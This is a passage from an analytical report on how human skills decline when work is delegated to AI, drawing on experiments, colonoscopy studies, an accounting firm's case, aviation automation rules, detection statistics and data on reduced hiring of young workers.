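Liu and colleagues also ran three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems, either alone or with a GPT-5 sidebar that had the answers ready. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

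Part of that gap came from a flaw in the design. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only six of the 191 with AI. People who were weak at math could stay in the AI group because the AI had solved the problems for them. The second experiment fixed this with a short test before the AI appeared. The gap then shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

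The third experiment tested reading comprehension and showed that the effect isn't confined to arithmetic. People who had used AI got 76% of the final questions right, compared with 89% for the others, and skipped more questions.

In the second experiment, the loss was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as those without AI. People who had AI but said they never used it solved the most, 89%. Ability or motivation probably explains their high score, and may also explain some of the difference between the other groups.

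Liu and colleagues' results show that brief use of AI can affect what people do without it. The researchers describe this as evidence for the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, but scoring six points lower on three fraction problems is very different from losing influence over the economy or the state. They also caution that nobody knows whether the effect lasts for hours or builds up over months of use.

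Measuring a rate of loss requires knowing how performance changes over time. Liu and colleagues tested people only once, immediately after removing the AI, so their results don't show this. The six-point loss can't be treated as a rate, because losing six points every ten minutes would implausibly leave people unable to solve a single problem after about two hours with a chatbot.

The people in these experiments almost certainly hadn't forgotten how to add fractions. Those who worked without AI had just practised on 11 or 12 problems, so they may have learned more. The AI users may have found the sudden return to unaided work tedious, and their pay didn't depend on getting the answers right, so they had much less reason to try than an engineer facing a power cut.

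In the straight-line formulas for skill decay, an immediate drop would belong in the constant term, not the monthly rate. If the drop fades after a night's sleep, it shouldn't appear in the estimate of A. To find out whether it lasts, researchers would have to retest the same people days and weeks later and compare those who kept using AI with those who had stopped.

### What the results imply for A

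The studies support only a provisional range for experienced endoscopists. The pessimistic case is a lag of three months, and the optimistic case is no detectable loss over about ten months to three years. The studies don't provide a value for translators, lawyers or planners, so applying the endoscopists' range to other work is an assumption. For never-skilling, A has to be estimated from the speed of cohort replacement.

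| Study | Exposure to AI | Measure without AI | Result | What it implies for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | About three months, on roughly half of examinations | Adenoma detection by 19 experienced doctors | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Three months or less for a loss of about a fifth, if AI caused it |
| Okumura and colleagues | Three years, on about half of examinations | Adenoma detection at one centre | No decline | More than three years where doctors keep practising unaided |
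| Pedersen and colleagues | One phase of AI use, followed by its removal | Detection of polyps of 5 mm or more by 13 doctors | No significant change | No large loss among experienced doctors after about ten months; smaller losses possible |
| Bastani and colleagues | Mathematics practice at school | Later unaided performance | Worse after ordinary AI help, less so with a tutor version | None: the students learned less |
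| Shen and Tamkin | Up to 35 minutes | Quiz on a new programming library | 4.15 points lower out of 27 | None: the skill was new |
| Yao | Observed use from 2018 to 2025 | Entry to supervised contests that ban AI | Pattern consistent with less skill where AI replaced practice | No value for an individual; relevant to replacement of workers |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Customer-service work with suggested replies | Performance during outages | Staff kept what they had learned | No loss seen during short outages |
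| Liu and colleagues | About 10 to 15 minutes | Three problems immediately afterwards | 6 to 17 percentage points fewer solved | None: a single immediate test can't give a rate |

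## Why a loss stays hidden while the tool works, and how to test for it

The Polish colonoscopy study was possible only because the centres ran their software on some days and not on others. Most workplaces leave their AI on all the time, so their recorded results can improve for years while the skills of their staff decline. The hidden time (B) is therefore hard to estimate and could be very long.

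### How good results can hide a loss

Suppose the planners in the invented port made errors in six of every 100 loading plans before they had the software. Now the software drafts the plans and the planners check them.

| | Software's errors per 100 plans | Share the planners catch | Errors that reach a ship | Errors planners would make alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | – | – | 6 | 6 |
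| 2027 | 3 | Two-thirds | 1 | 6 |
| 2030 | 2 | Half | 1 | 8 |

By 2030 the planners are worse at planning and checking, but an update has improved the software enough to compensate. The port's quality figure is still one error per 100 plans, far better than before. If the software makes errors at rate e and people catch a share c of them, errors get through at a rate of e × (1 − c), so a fall in c doesn't show in the quality figure if e falls far enough.

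Counting the errors that planners catch doesn't help much, because better software explains part of the drop from two per 100 plans to one and can appear to explain all of it. To find c, the port would have to plant known errors in the plans and count how many the planners find. Even then, it would measure only how well they check plans, which is a different skill from making them.

The same problem arises with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that developers judge agents by speed, accuracy and throughput and treat human oversight as a separate matter. They cite research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent's code was correct if it passed its automated tests. When the firm's quality figures come from those same tests, a fault that the tests miss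 goes unnoticed by the reviewer and doesn't appear in the figures. This is a position paper, and some of its evidence about coding agents comes from programmers' own accounts. Its central worry is that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails, which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation.

### Waiting for something to go wrong

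If nobody tests for the loss, it becomes apparent when the tool breaks down, the firm withdraws it, or a case arises that it can't handle. Suppose such events happen independently at an average rate of r a year. The mean wait for the first one is 1/r years, and the probability of none in t years is e^(−rt), where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

If an event happens once every four years on average, r is 0.25 and the mean wait is four years. The chance of no event in five years is e^(−1.25), or about 29%, and the chance of waiting more than nine years is about 10%. Even after five years without an event, the mean wait for the next one is still four years.

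These figures assume that every event exposes the loss, but during a one-hour outage staff can put the work aside until the system is back. If only half of the events last long enough to matter, the mean wait doubles to eight years, and the chance of learning nothing in five years rises to about 54%. A more reliable tool also lowers r, which lengthens B and gives staff even less practice.

Withdrawing a tool reveals a loss only if someone looks for it. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) discusses the experimental recruiting software that Amazon developed from 2014 and dropped because it marked down women. Reporters covered the bias in detail, but no independently verified account describes how years of seeing the software's scores affected the recruiters' own judgement. The paper is conceptual and presents no new data, and the Amazon case is mainly useful here as an example of an opportunity to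 check for such a loss that nobody is known to have used.

### Seven or eight years at an accounting firm

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gives dates for what happened at an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees, which it calls AccComp. Some of the firm's accountants tracked how clients' buildings, vehicles and machinery lost value. The work is difficult there because the country's tax and accounting rules treat this loss of value differently, and the gap can build up over years.

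In 2008 the firm adopted a program that did nearly all of this. Accountants entered the price of an item and the method of depreciation, and the program calculated the figures and filled in a report that matched the official tax form. Questions from the tax office, once routine, almost stopped. When one did arrive, the program supplied an answer, which one accountant said she copied and pasted. The software therefore removed the outside criticism that might have exposed how little the staff now understood.

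The firm tried to preserve the skill by making one accountant responsible for attending outside courses and teaching the others what they covered. But it only encouraged the others to train and never assessed them, and one recalled losing interest during the internal sessions because the rules were already built into the program.

In 2015 managers replaced the program with a general accounting system to simplify the firm's computing. They didn't know how heavily the accountants relied on the old program, and the one designated expert left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax office asked why balance sheets didn't match. The accountants had failed to allocate the differences between the two kinds of depreciation, which the old program had done without their noticing. The firm had to hire consultants from the program's supplier to correct the accounts.

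By these dates, seven to eight years passed between adoption and discovery. The earlier *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) puts the start of use in 2005 and quotes an accountant who said they noticed the missing step only after a year, which would make the gap about 11 years. The 2023 article draws on more interviews, including later ones in which the researchers raised inconsistencies with the staff, so its dates are probably more reliable.

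The seven or eight years include both A and B. Nobody tested the accountants during that time, so the length of each is unknown. If their skill had fallen by the stated amount after two years, B was five or six years; if that took five years, B was two or three. At least one accountant had no A, because she had never done this work by hand before the program arrived. The evidence of lost skill comes from interviews after the event, and only three of the people interviewed in the earlier study had worked with both systems.

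One case is weak evidence of how long other firms would go before discovering a loss. If waits follow the constant-rate model, a single wait of seven years is statistically compatible with an average anywhere from about two years to more than 250. Published cases will also tend to have shorter waits, because firms that still use such a program haven't discovered a loss that anyone could study.

### Whether people notice their own decline

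Staff may not report a loss of skill before an outage exposes it, and at AccComp they didn't. One experienced accountant told Rinta-Kahila and colleagues that she had seen no danger because the program worked, and another had no worries at all. When the firm was planning the new system, the accountants couldn't list the functions they needed because they didn't know everything the old one did.

Confidence can also be misleading during a task. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over about six months and gave them mathematical problems to solve, with ChatGPT available (*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, 2026). On the hardest kind, 47.8% of answers were correct, but the share of people who believed they had answered correctly was 34.6 percentage points higher. The groups were small, with 21 to 36 people each time, and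 there was no comparison group without AI.

That result concerns overconfidence in particular answers. Someone who overrates their answers today might still have a fair idea of whether they used to be better. To measure how well people judge their own decline, researchers would have to test them twice without AI, years apart, and ask them before the second test how much ability they thought they had lost.

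The wording of the question seems to matter. On those same problems, the share of people who thought they could prove the answer was 13.8 points lower than the share who believed it. Asking staff to explain a result may therefore be more informative than asking whether they feel competent. When AccComp's head of department, who knew the work well, asked an accountant where some figures in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the program's report. Any manager at the firm could have asked the same question years earlier with almost no effort.

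Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest watching whether people know what the software is doing, keep their own knowledge up to date, and really check the results. Lapses in any of these may give an early warning, but they don't measure how far performance has fallen. A manager could treat a lapse as a reason to run a proper test.

### How long aviation took to accept the problem

Recognition time (C) was short at AccComp, probably because angry clients and possible penalties made the loss hard to deny. Aviation took far longer to move from early warnings to binding rules, even though it had a regulator and professional accident investigators. Most of the dates below come from the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines.

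| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1982 | The Boeing 767, one of the first airliners with a computer able to manage most of a flight, enters service |
| June 1996 | An FAA team reports on how crews and automated cockpits work together |
| 2010 | A Flight Safety Foundation study finds pilots' manual flying below the FAA's standard |
| January 2013 | The FAA issues its alert on manual flying |
| November 2013 | The FAA publishes a training rule that covers manual flying |
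| January 2016 | Auditors report that the FAA hasn't checked whether airlines acted on the alert |
| May 2017 | The FAA issues a more detailed alert |
| 2019 | Airlines have to comply with the training rule |

The first alert came about 30 years after the first of these aircraft. That period, counted from first availability, covers A, B and C together, and nobody can say when pilots' skill had fallen by a given amount.

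C depends on what counts as the measurement. The 2010 study scored pilots on a five-point scale on which they needed a 4, and their averages ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for take-offs. C is about three years if counted from that study to the alert, and more than 16 years if counted from the 1996 report. Three years is more defensible, because the 1996 report was closer to a warning than to a measurement of lost skill. That figure is also close to the three years and five months that the Polish colonoscopy results took to be published.

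The alert, the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), reported that an analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors, and it encouraged but did not require airlines to give pilots more chances to fly by hand. Three years later the auditors found that the FAA had no way of telling how often pilots did so, although by its own estimate crews used automation for 90% of flight time. According to PBS, the 2009 crash of an airliner near Buffalo helped prompt the training rule, but airlines didn't have to comply with it until six years after the alert. Those six years come after acceptance, so they are the kind of hesitation that has to be added to D.

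The second alert, the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), went further by asking airlines to assess manual flying in all their training and to encourage crews to occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand. It also listed the experiment by Casner and colleagues, published three years earlier, among its related guidance.

Airlines have simulators, flight recorders and a regulator that reads the accident reports. A translation agency or a law firm has nothing similar. Judging from two cases, a loss may therefore take more than three years to notice in much of the work that people now give to AI, unless an outsider such as the tax office exposes it sooner.

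### How many cases a test needs

An employer who doesn't want to wait for an accident has to measure unassisted performance, and for a skill with yes-or-no results the number of cases decides how long this takes. To compare two periods, the number needed in each is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates before and after. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall (80% power). For the fall in the Polish study, from 28.4% to 22.4%, n is about 820.

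| Fall in detection rate | Unaided examinations in each period | One doctor doing 300 a year | 19 doctors doing 300 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4% to 25.4% | 3,430 | 11 years | 7 months |
| 28.4% to 22.4% | 820 | 2.7 years | 7 to 8 weeks |
| 28.4% to 16.4% | 190 | 7 months | 12 days |

Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many examinations. The times cover only the later period and assume that good records exist from before the software and that every examination is unaided. If a doctor uses the software half the time, a six-point fall would take five and a half years to detect. At the Polish centres' actual pace, it would have taken almost four months.

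Pooling therefore shortens B from years to months, but the result applies only to the group. One doctor can become much worse while the average stays steady, and a hospital would still have to wait 2.7 years to detect that doctor's decline. Pooled records can also mislead if the mix of patients changes, as it may have in Poland.

Scores on a scale give more information than yes-or-no results. If an employer tests the same people twice on a standard exercise and their two scores correlate at 0.7, about 20 people are enough to detect an average fall of half a standard deviation with 80% power. This is a reason to test people on prepared cases rather than count errors in their daily work, at least where someone can write a realistic test.

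### Ways to find the loss sooner

Periodic unaided tests are the simplest option. If the loss can happen at any time between tests that are T years apart, the next test comes T/2 years later on average. If each test detects the loss with probability π, missed detections add an average of T × (1 − π)/π to the delay. A yearly test gives an average B of nine months if π is 80%, or a year and a half if π is only 50%. For an employer who waits for one revealing event every four years, the average is four years.

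These tests take staff time, and someone has to write new cases so that people can't rely on remembering the old ones. People also prepare for tests, so a good score may come from someone who revised the night before and would do worse in a real emergency. Safety specialists cited by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General believed that pilots would concentrate on whatever skills their examiners assessed, which helps with those skills but not the rest. Of 19 airline simulator training plans the auditors reviewed, only five specifically mentioned monitoring the aircraft and its automation, which takes up most of a modern pilot's working day.

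Removing AI on randomly chosen days tests people in their ordinary state. The 19 doctors in the table together do 5,700 examinations a year, so one day in ten without software would produce 570 unaided examinations a year and take 17 months to reach 820. One day in five would take under nine months. On those days, the people who benefit from the tool would lose that benefit. If the software found adenomas in an extra five patients per 100, those 820 examinations would leave about 41 people with a growth that the doctor would have found with the software. A hospital might reasonably refuse to run such a test, whereas a marketing department would lose only some speed.

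The days without AI have to be chosen at random, because staff who know the schedule can move hard cases to days when the AI is on, which would make the unaided results look better than they should. Staff may try less hard on days without the AI, which would exaggerate the loss. The unaided days also give staff practice, which is good for the department but makes its results a poor guide to places where the AI is always on.

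Drills show what happens in a failure, including whether people notice it and know who should do what. Switching off a live system can cause the harm the drill is meant to prevent, so airlines use simulators. The training the FAA added before its 2017 alert includes recovering from a stall and flying by hand when the airspeed readings are unreliable. Simulator time is expensive, and most office work has no simulator, though an old case file and a computer with no AI on it would often be enough. Drills are usually short and cover only the faults that someone thought of. An afternoon without software doesn't show whether a team could manage for a month. In the experiment with pilots, those who said they sometimes practised instrument faults handled them no better than the others.

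Reserving some tasks for people produces unaided results all year without a special exercise. It also gives them regular practice, so it may lengthen A as well as shorten B. The drawback is that part of the work stays slow permanently, and a manager under pressure to cut costs will notice this every month. The choice of tasks matters because staff who keep only the easy cases will have good records but little skill at the hard ones. The FAA advised hand-flying under conditions such as a low workload, which is sensible for safety, but performance in those conditions shows little about how a tired crew would cope in bad weather.

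Too few people may also hold the reserved knowledge. AccComp had in effect reserved the understanding of its tax rules for one employee, and lost it when that employee resigned. Fixed quotas for hand-flying would spread the practice, but the FAA's 2017 alert told airlines to avoid quotas unless scientific evidence supported the number, and to let the captain decide case by case. This guidance leaves open how much hand-flying is enough.

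Differences between employers could help answer that question. The European regulator EASA found that some airlines required full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encouraged pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. Testing pilots from both kinds of airline in the same simulator would roughly show how much the practice helps, provided the airlines recorded how often their pilots flew by hand. Any employer can keep such a log of unaided work with little effort. Without one, a later test can't link a loss of skill to how much people had practiced.

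## How long it takes for workers trained with AI to replace those trained without it

Average skill can also fall as workers who trained with AI replace those who trained without it (cohort replacement). The loss time (A) then depends on how quickly the workforce turns over and how much less skilled the new workers are, rather than on how fast anyone forgets.

### Separating forgetting from replacement

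The demographer Norman Ryder argued in *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (1965) that a society can change even if its members don't, because people shaped by one period die and people shaped by another replace them. The same reasoning applies to skills if a cohort means everyone who started the work in the same year.

Suppose a workforce stays the same size and a share r of it is replaced between two tests. Then:

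change in average = (1 − r) × (change in stayers' score) + r × (entrants' score − leavers' score)

The first term is the decline within cohorts and the second is the effect of replacement. Say a hospital replaces a quarter of its radiologists in ten years. The radiologists who stay go from scoring 100 points without AI to scoring 96, which lowers the average by three points. The entrants score 60 and the people they replaced scored 100, which lowers the average by another ten. Refresher courses for the existing staff could have prevented at most three points of the 13-point decline.

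This formula requires knowing who stayed and who left, but many surveys question different people each time. For those, the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh proposed a regression in 1989. He used people's year of birth, and the version for a workforce would use their year of entry:

score = a + b₁ × (year of test) + b₂ × (year of entry)

Here b₁ estimates how much each cohort changes per year, and b₂ how much each year's entrants differ from the previous year's. Multiplying b₁ by the years between the first and last tests gives the decline within cohorts. Multiplying b₂ by the change in the average year of entry gives the effect of replacement. The method suits gradual change, because if a tool transforms training in a single year, a straight line spreads the drop over other years as well.

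Experience is harder to account for, because recent entrants would score lower than veterans even if AI had never existed, and the regression attributes that difference to their year of entry. Adding years of experience as a third variable doesn't help, because it equals the year of the test minus the year of entry. A fair comparison would be between people who started in 2026 and people who started in 2016, each tested after four years of work. That requires a test from 2020, so an employer who didn't run one then can't make the comparison.

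### Forty years or four

In a profession with 40-year careers and equal numbers of people at every stage, one person in 40 retires each year, so half the workforce is new after 20 years. If entrants reach 60% of the skill their predecessors had at the same stage, and existing staff keep all of theirs, the workforce's average on this measure falls by one percentage point a year, because people who score 40 points lower replace 2.5% of the workforce annually.

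A single employer's staff can turn over much faster. If people stay for four years on average and are equally likely to leave at any time, the share of the original staff still there after t years is e^(−t/4). Half have gone after 4 × ln 2 years, or about 2.8 years.

| Turnover | Skill that entrants reach | Half replaced | Average down 10 points | Average down 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40-year careers, even ages | 60% | 20 years | 10 years | 20 years |
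| 40-year careers, even ages | 80% | 20 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| Four-year mean stay, random exits | 60% | 2.8 years | 1.2 years | 2.8 years |
| Four-year mean stay, random exits | 80% | 2.8 years | 2.8 years | Never quite |

Employers can substitute their own turnover figures, but the 60% and 80% are guesses. The experiments on learning with AI covered coursework or half an hour of programming, and none of them followed trainees into their careers.

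The figures in the four-year rows also depend on every new hire having trained with AI. Many firms hire from competitors and get some people who learned by hand. If half of the hires learned by hand, the average at the 60% level takes 2.8 years to fall ten points instead of 1.2, and it never falls by more than 20 points as long as that share holds. But most people who leave a firm after four years go on working somewhere else, so across the profession the supply of hand-trained people shrinks at the 40-year rate. Firms that pay badly would presumably run out of them first.

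For cohort replacement, the natural delegation date is the year people trained with AI start work. A student who began a four-year American degree in autumn 2022 had access to ChatGPT from the end of the first term, so for many graduate jobs the date is 2026. If entrants are at the 60% level, they would bring the average down ten points by 2036. Professions with longer training start later, but a profession where half the staff are within ten years of retirement would complete the first half of the change twice as fast.

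### What happens when employers train fewer people

Employers who use AI may also take on fewer trainees. This reduces the number of skilled people, but it can make the average skill level look better.

Suppose the profession with 40-year careers has 1,000 members and normally recruits 25 a year. After 20 years of recruits at the 60% level, it has 500 old members and 500 new ones, with an average score of 80. If it had halved its intake at the start, it would have 500 old members and 250 new ones, with an average of almost 87. The smaller workforce would look better on average test scores alone, but its total skill would equal that of 650 fully skilled people, compared with 800 for the larger one.

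Long training delays the effect of a smaller intake. Suppose 40 people a year start ten years of training and then work as specialists for 30 years, which gives 1,200 specialists. In 2027 employers halve the intake to 20. Forty people still qualify each year through 2036, because they were already in training, so the number of specialists doesn't change. In 2037 only 20 qualify while 40 retire. The total then falls by 20 a year and is down 10% by the end of 2042.

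Even if employers notice the first small class in 2037 and restore the intake at once, nine more small classes will already be in training. The number of specialists falls to 1,000 by the end of 2046 and stays there until the small classes begin to retire, unless employers train more than 40 people a year. Counting trainees instead of specialists would have revealed the coming shortage ten years earlier.

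### Whether employers already hire fewer young people

The best-known evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which tracks between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month through the payroll company ADP. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work large language models could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, this gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

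Employers reduced young people's employment mostly by hiring fewer of them rather than by dismissing more. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, with no similar decline in those where people mostly use it to assist their own work.

The 19% refers to the number of young people employed, whereas the training model uses the number who start each year. A fifth is still a reasonable first guess for the shortfall in recruits, because a 25-year-old in June 2026 was at most 22 when ChatGPT appeared, so most of this group started their careers afterwards. In the example with ten-year training, if the yearly intake were 32 instead of 40, a fifth fewer specialists would qualify each year after ten years, and the total would take another 15 years to fall by 10%.

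Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. Employment in the most exposed occupations rose and then fell relative to the least exposed ones during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed. By November 2022 it was back to about its 2018–19 level, and it has since fallen some 17 points below that, so a return to normal can't explain the later decline. Education is a more serious complication, because adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap between the most and least exposed groups, from 18% to 9%. Disrupted schooling during the pandemic may have made young graduates less attractive to employers. Or AI may be best at the kind of written-down knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

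The ADP payroll sample also overrepresents large firms. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 points in the ADP data. In the American Community Survey, a government household survey, it was only two points and could be zero. In professional, information and financial services, the gap was 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. The evidence for a smaller intake is therefore much firmer for accountants and programmers than for teachers or nurses.

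Official employment records support the general pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that in the industries and states most exposed to AI, hiring of 22- to 24-year-olds dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, and their employment fell by 12% over the next ten quarters. The immediate drop is a little suspicious, because few American firms were using AI even a year later. Some employers may have stopped hiring in anticipation of AI, but there may also have been another cause.

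### Remote work as a rival explanation

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that much of the "something else" was working from home. Managers find it harder to supervise and teach beginners they rarely see, so beginners become a worse investment. The paper cites research in which engineers who sat near their coworkers received 18.3% more feedback on their code, with the largest gains for younger staff.

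Jobs that people can do from home are largely the same jobs that AI can help with (the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77), so a study that measures only remote work or only AI may attribute the effect of one to the other. Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they analyzed either factor alone, the junior share of hires by 2025 was about five percentage points lower in occupations with high exposure to it than in those with low exposure. When they analyzed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often could be due to chance.

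Harvard economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that junior workers' share of hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. This timing also points to remote work as a cause. Deming thinks the effects of remote work and AI are connected, because remote work broke junior jobs into routine written tasks that software could later take over.

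Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't reproduce the result with payroll data. When they allow for remote work, their gap shrinks only from 18% to 15%, and the gap also appears in occupations that people can't easily do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists. They suspect that the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online CVs and job advertisements. The payroll gap has also continued to widen in 2026, after Lambert and Schindler's data end. Remote work probably started the decline in many occupations and AI has probably contributed more recently, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

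The cause matters less to the supply of specialists than the dispute suggests, because a firm that didn't hire a trainee in 2023 will have one fewer specialist in 2033 whatever its reason. It matters more for choosing a remedy. If remote work is the cause, employers could fix much of the problem by learning to manage hybrid teams better, as Lambert and Schindler hope.

### Why graduate unemployment hasn't jumped

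Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026, although one might be expected if employers had cut back on beginners. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate, to compare these months with earlier summers, when the rate averaged between 6.3% and 7.8% according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*. Unemployment also didn't rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. Counting graduates who said they wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed added almost two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase.

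This doesn't contradict the payroll figures, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the lost jobs, so total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample fell by only about 2%. A graduate who wanted to be an accountant and now manages a café doesn't raise the unemployment rate, but in ten years there will be one fewer experienced accountant. Fairlie and Wu's finding is good news about young people's chances of having an income, but it is weak evidence about which skills they are acquiring.

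### How AI can undermine apprenticeship

Employers train beginners partly because beginners do useful work while they learn. If a trainee's drafting is worth $90,000 a year to a law firm and the partners' teaching time costs $30,000, the firm can afford to pay the trainee up to $60,000. If software then takes over most of the drafting and the trainee's remaining work is worth $50,000, the firm can afford only $20,000, which isn't enough to live on in most cities with large law firms.

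The training may be worth far more than that to the trainee over a career, but the trainee can't easily borrow against it, because a bank can't seize a skill such as legal judgement if the borrower defaults. Garicano and Rayo's *Training in the Age of AI* (2025) studies when this kind of bargain between one expert and one novice remains worthwhile for both.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) extends the problem to a whole economy and finds that training can get worse even if every beginner still has a job. In the model, people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Novices learn tacit knowledge, which is skill that nobody can fully write down, and become exactly as good as the expert they worked for. Each expert needs several novices to produce anything. If that number is n and the two generations are equally large, only the best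 1/n of experts train anyone.

Suppose each expert takes on four novices, so the best quarter of experts train the entire next generation. If machines take over enough routine work that each expert takes on only two, half the novices have to learn from experts who previously weren't good enough to attract any. The best half of experts now do the training, and the average teacher drops from about the 88th percentile of experts to the 75th, even though every novice still has a job.

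Output rises as soon as the machines arrive, but the effect on skill appears only when the novices become experts, which would take 10 or 20 years in real life. In the model, novices can't prevent this by offering to work for free, because a sufficiently good expert still prefers the more productive machine.

Automation can also have the opposite effect in Ide's model. If it reduces the time an expert spends supervising each project, the best experts can run more projects and may end up with more novices in total. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic version better, but that evidence is thin, mostly the same employment figures and some anecdotes about graduates who join smaller firms. The model also relies on the strong assumption that novices copy their teachers exactly. It shows how a loss could happen but doesn't give a rate.

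### Surgical trainees with less to do

Some surgical trainees kept their jobs but lost much of their practice when operations became robotic. For *Shadow Learning* (2019), Matthew Beane spent two years observing open and robotic operations at five sites and interviewed people at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. In open surgery, a surgeon needs other people's hands to help, so trainees take part from the beginning and gradually do more. In robotic surgery, one surgeon can control the instruments from a console, and trainees spent much more of their time watching.

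Only a minority of the surgical trainees became competent with the robot, largely by learning outside the hospitals' official training. They specialised early at the expense of general surgery, rehearsed on their own, and took opportunities to operate near the limit of their ability with little supervision. The official training didn't work well for the rest.

These robots weren't AI and didn't operate by themselves, so Beane's results don't measure how much trainees lose when software makes decisions. They do show that a tool can deprive trainees of practice without replacing them or the expert, because the expert no longer needs help. They also suggest a flaw in models that give every entrant the same score. An average of 60 could mean that everyone reaches 60, or that a fifth of entrants reach 100 and the rest reach 50. In the second case, a hospital's ability to cope without the tool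 would depend on who was working.

### Could AI train people faster?

AI might also speed up training. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) recounts that in the study of customer-service staff who retained what they had learned when the AI assistant was down, novices and less skilled workers gained much more from the assistant than experienced ones. The assistant seems to have passed on the habits of the best workers. If entrants in other jobs learned this way and became more skilled than their predecessors, average skill would rise each year as new cohorts replaced old ones.

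Whether this happens probably depends on whether the trainee or the AI does the reasoning. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes medical tasks in which AI supports a trainee's reasoning from tasks it does instead of the trainee, and recommends keeping some for human teachers alone. It also warns about "mis-skilling", where a trainee learns something wrong and mistakes it for real competence. The scheme is a proposal without trial results, and it relies on trainees recognising which kind of task they face. The paper cites a study in which 95% to 98% of 157 first-year medical students overestimated their performance with simulated patients, so teachers would probably have to make that judgement for beginners.

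However, better teaching can't make up for having fewer trainees. In the example with 20 trainees a year instead of 40, the number of specialists would eventually settle at 600 rather than 1,200. If AI cut the training from ten years to seven and people retired at the same age, each would work as a specialist for 33 years, and the number would settle at 660. Faster training does more to shorten a shortage once employers start recruiting again.

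Many skills can decline without harm because future jobs will need different ones. A decline matters for this calculation only if people might have to do the task without the tool, and few accountants will ever need to add up long columns by hand. But new jobs don't protect the skills that would be needed in an outage, and they may come late. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses show up before job creation. If that holds for AI, young people will miss some years of training in the old work before they can train in the new work, and employers who might one day need the old skills will have only the older cohorts to rely on.

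## How fast organisations forget

A firm may be unable to do its old work even if it still employs people trained to do it by hand, because no one employee holds some of the firm's knowledge. Organisational forgetting therefore needs its own estimate of loss time (A). Economists have been trying to produce one since 1990, mostly using data from factories.

### What an organisation knows

In the invented port, loading a ship without the software depends on shared routines and local knowledge as well as good planners. The planners have to call the crane crews before the plan is final, in an order that everyone follows out of habit. They need to know which colleague understands dangerous cargo and which shipping lines understate their weights. They may keep heavy containers away from one end of the quay because the ground is soft there, though nobody wrote that down. The old plans are still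 on file, but they are full of abbreviations that only people who worked there can read. A refresher course could restore every planner's individual skills without restoring any of this knowledge.

Records help an organisation remember only if people use them. The essay *Organizational Memory Loss* argues that firms write down the lessons of one project and then start the next without consulting them, so the lessons fade much as an unpractised skill does.

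Firms also forget some things on purpose, and may benefit from it, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Organizational Forgetting* points out.

### The standard model

Economists treat an organisation's knowledge as a stock that grows with each unit of work and shrinks every month:

K(this month) = λ × K(last month) + new experience

K is the organisation's stock of knowledge, usually counted in units produced, and λ is the fraction that survives from one month to the next. If λ is 1, nothing fades and K equals the organisation's total output to date. If work stops, half the stock is gone after ln 0.5 ÷ ln λ months, which is 13.5 months at a λ of 0.95 and 2.4 months at 0.75.

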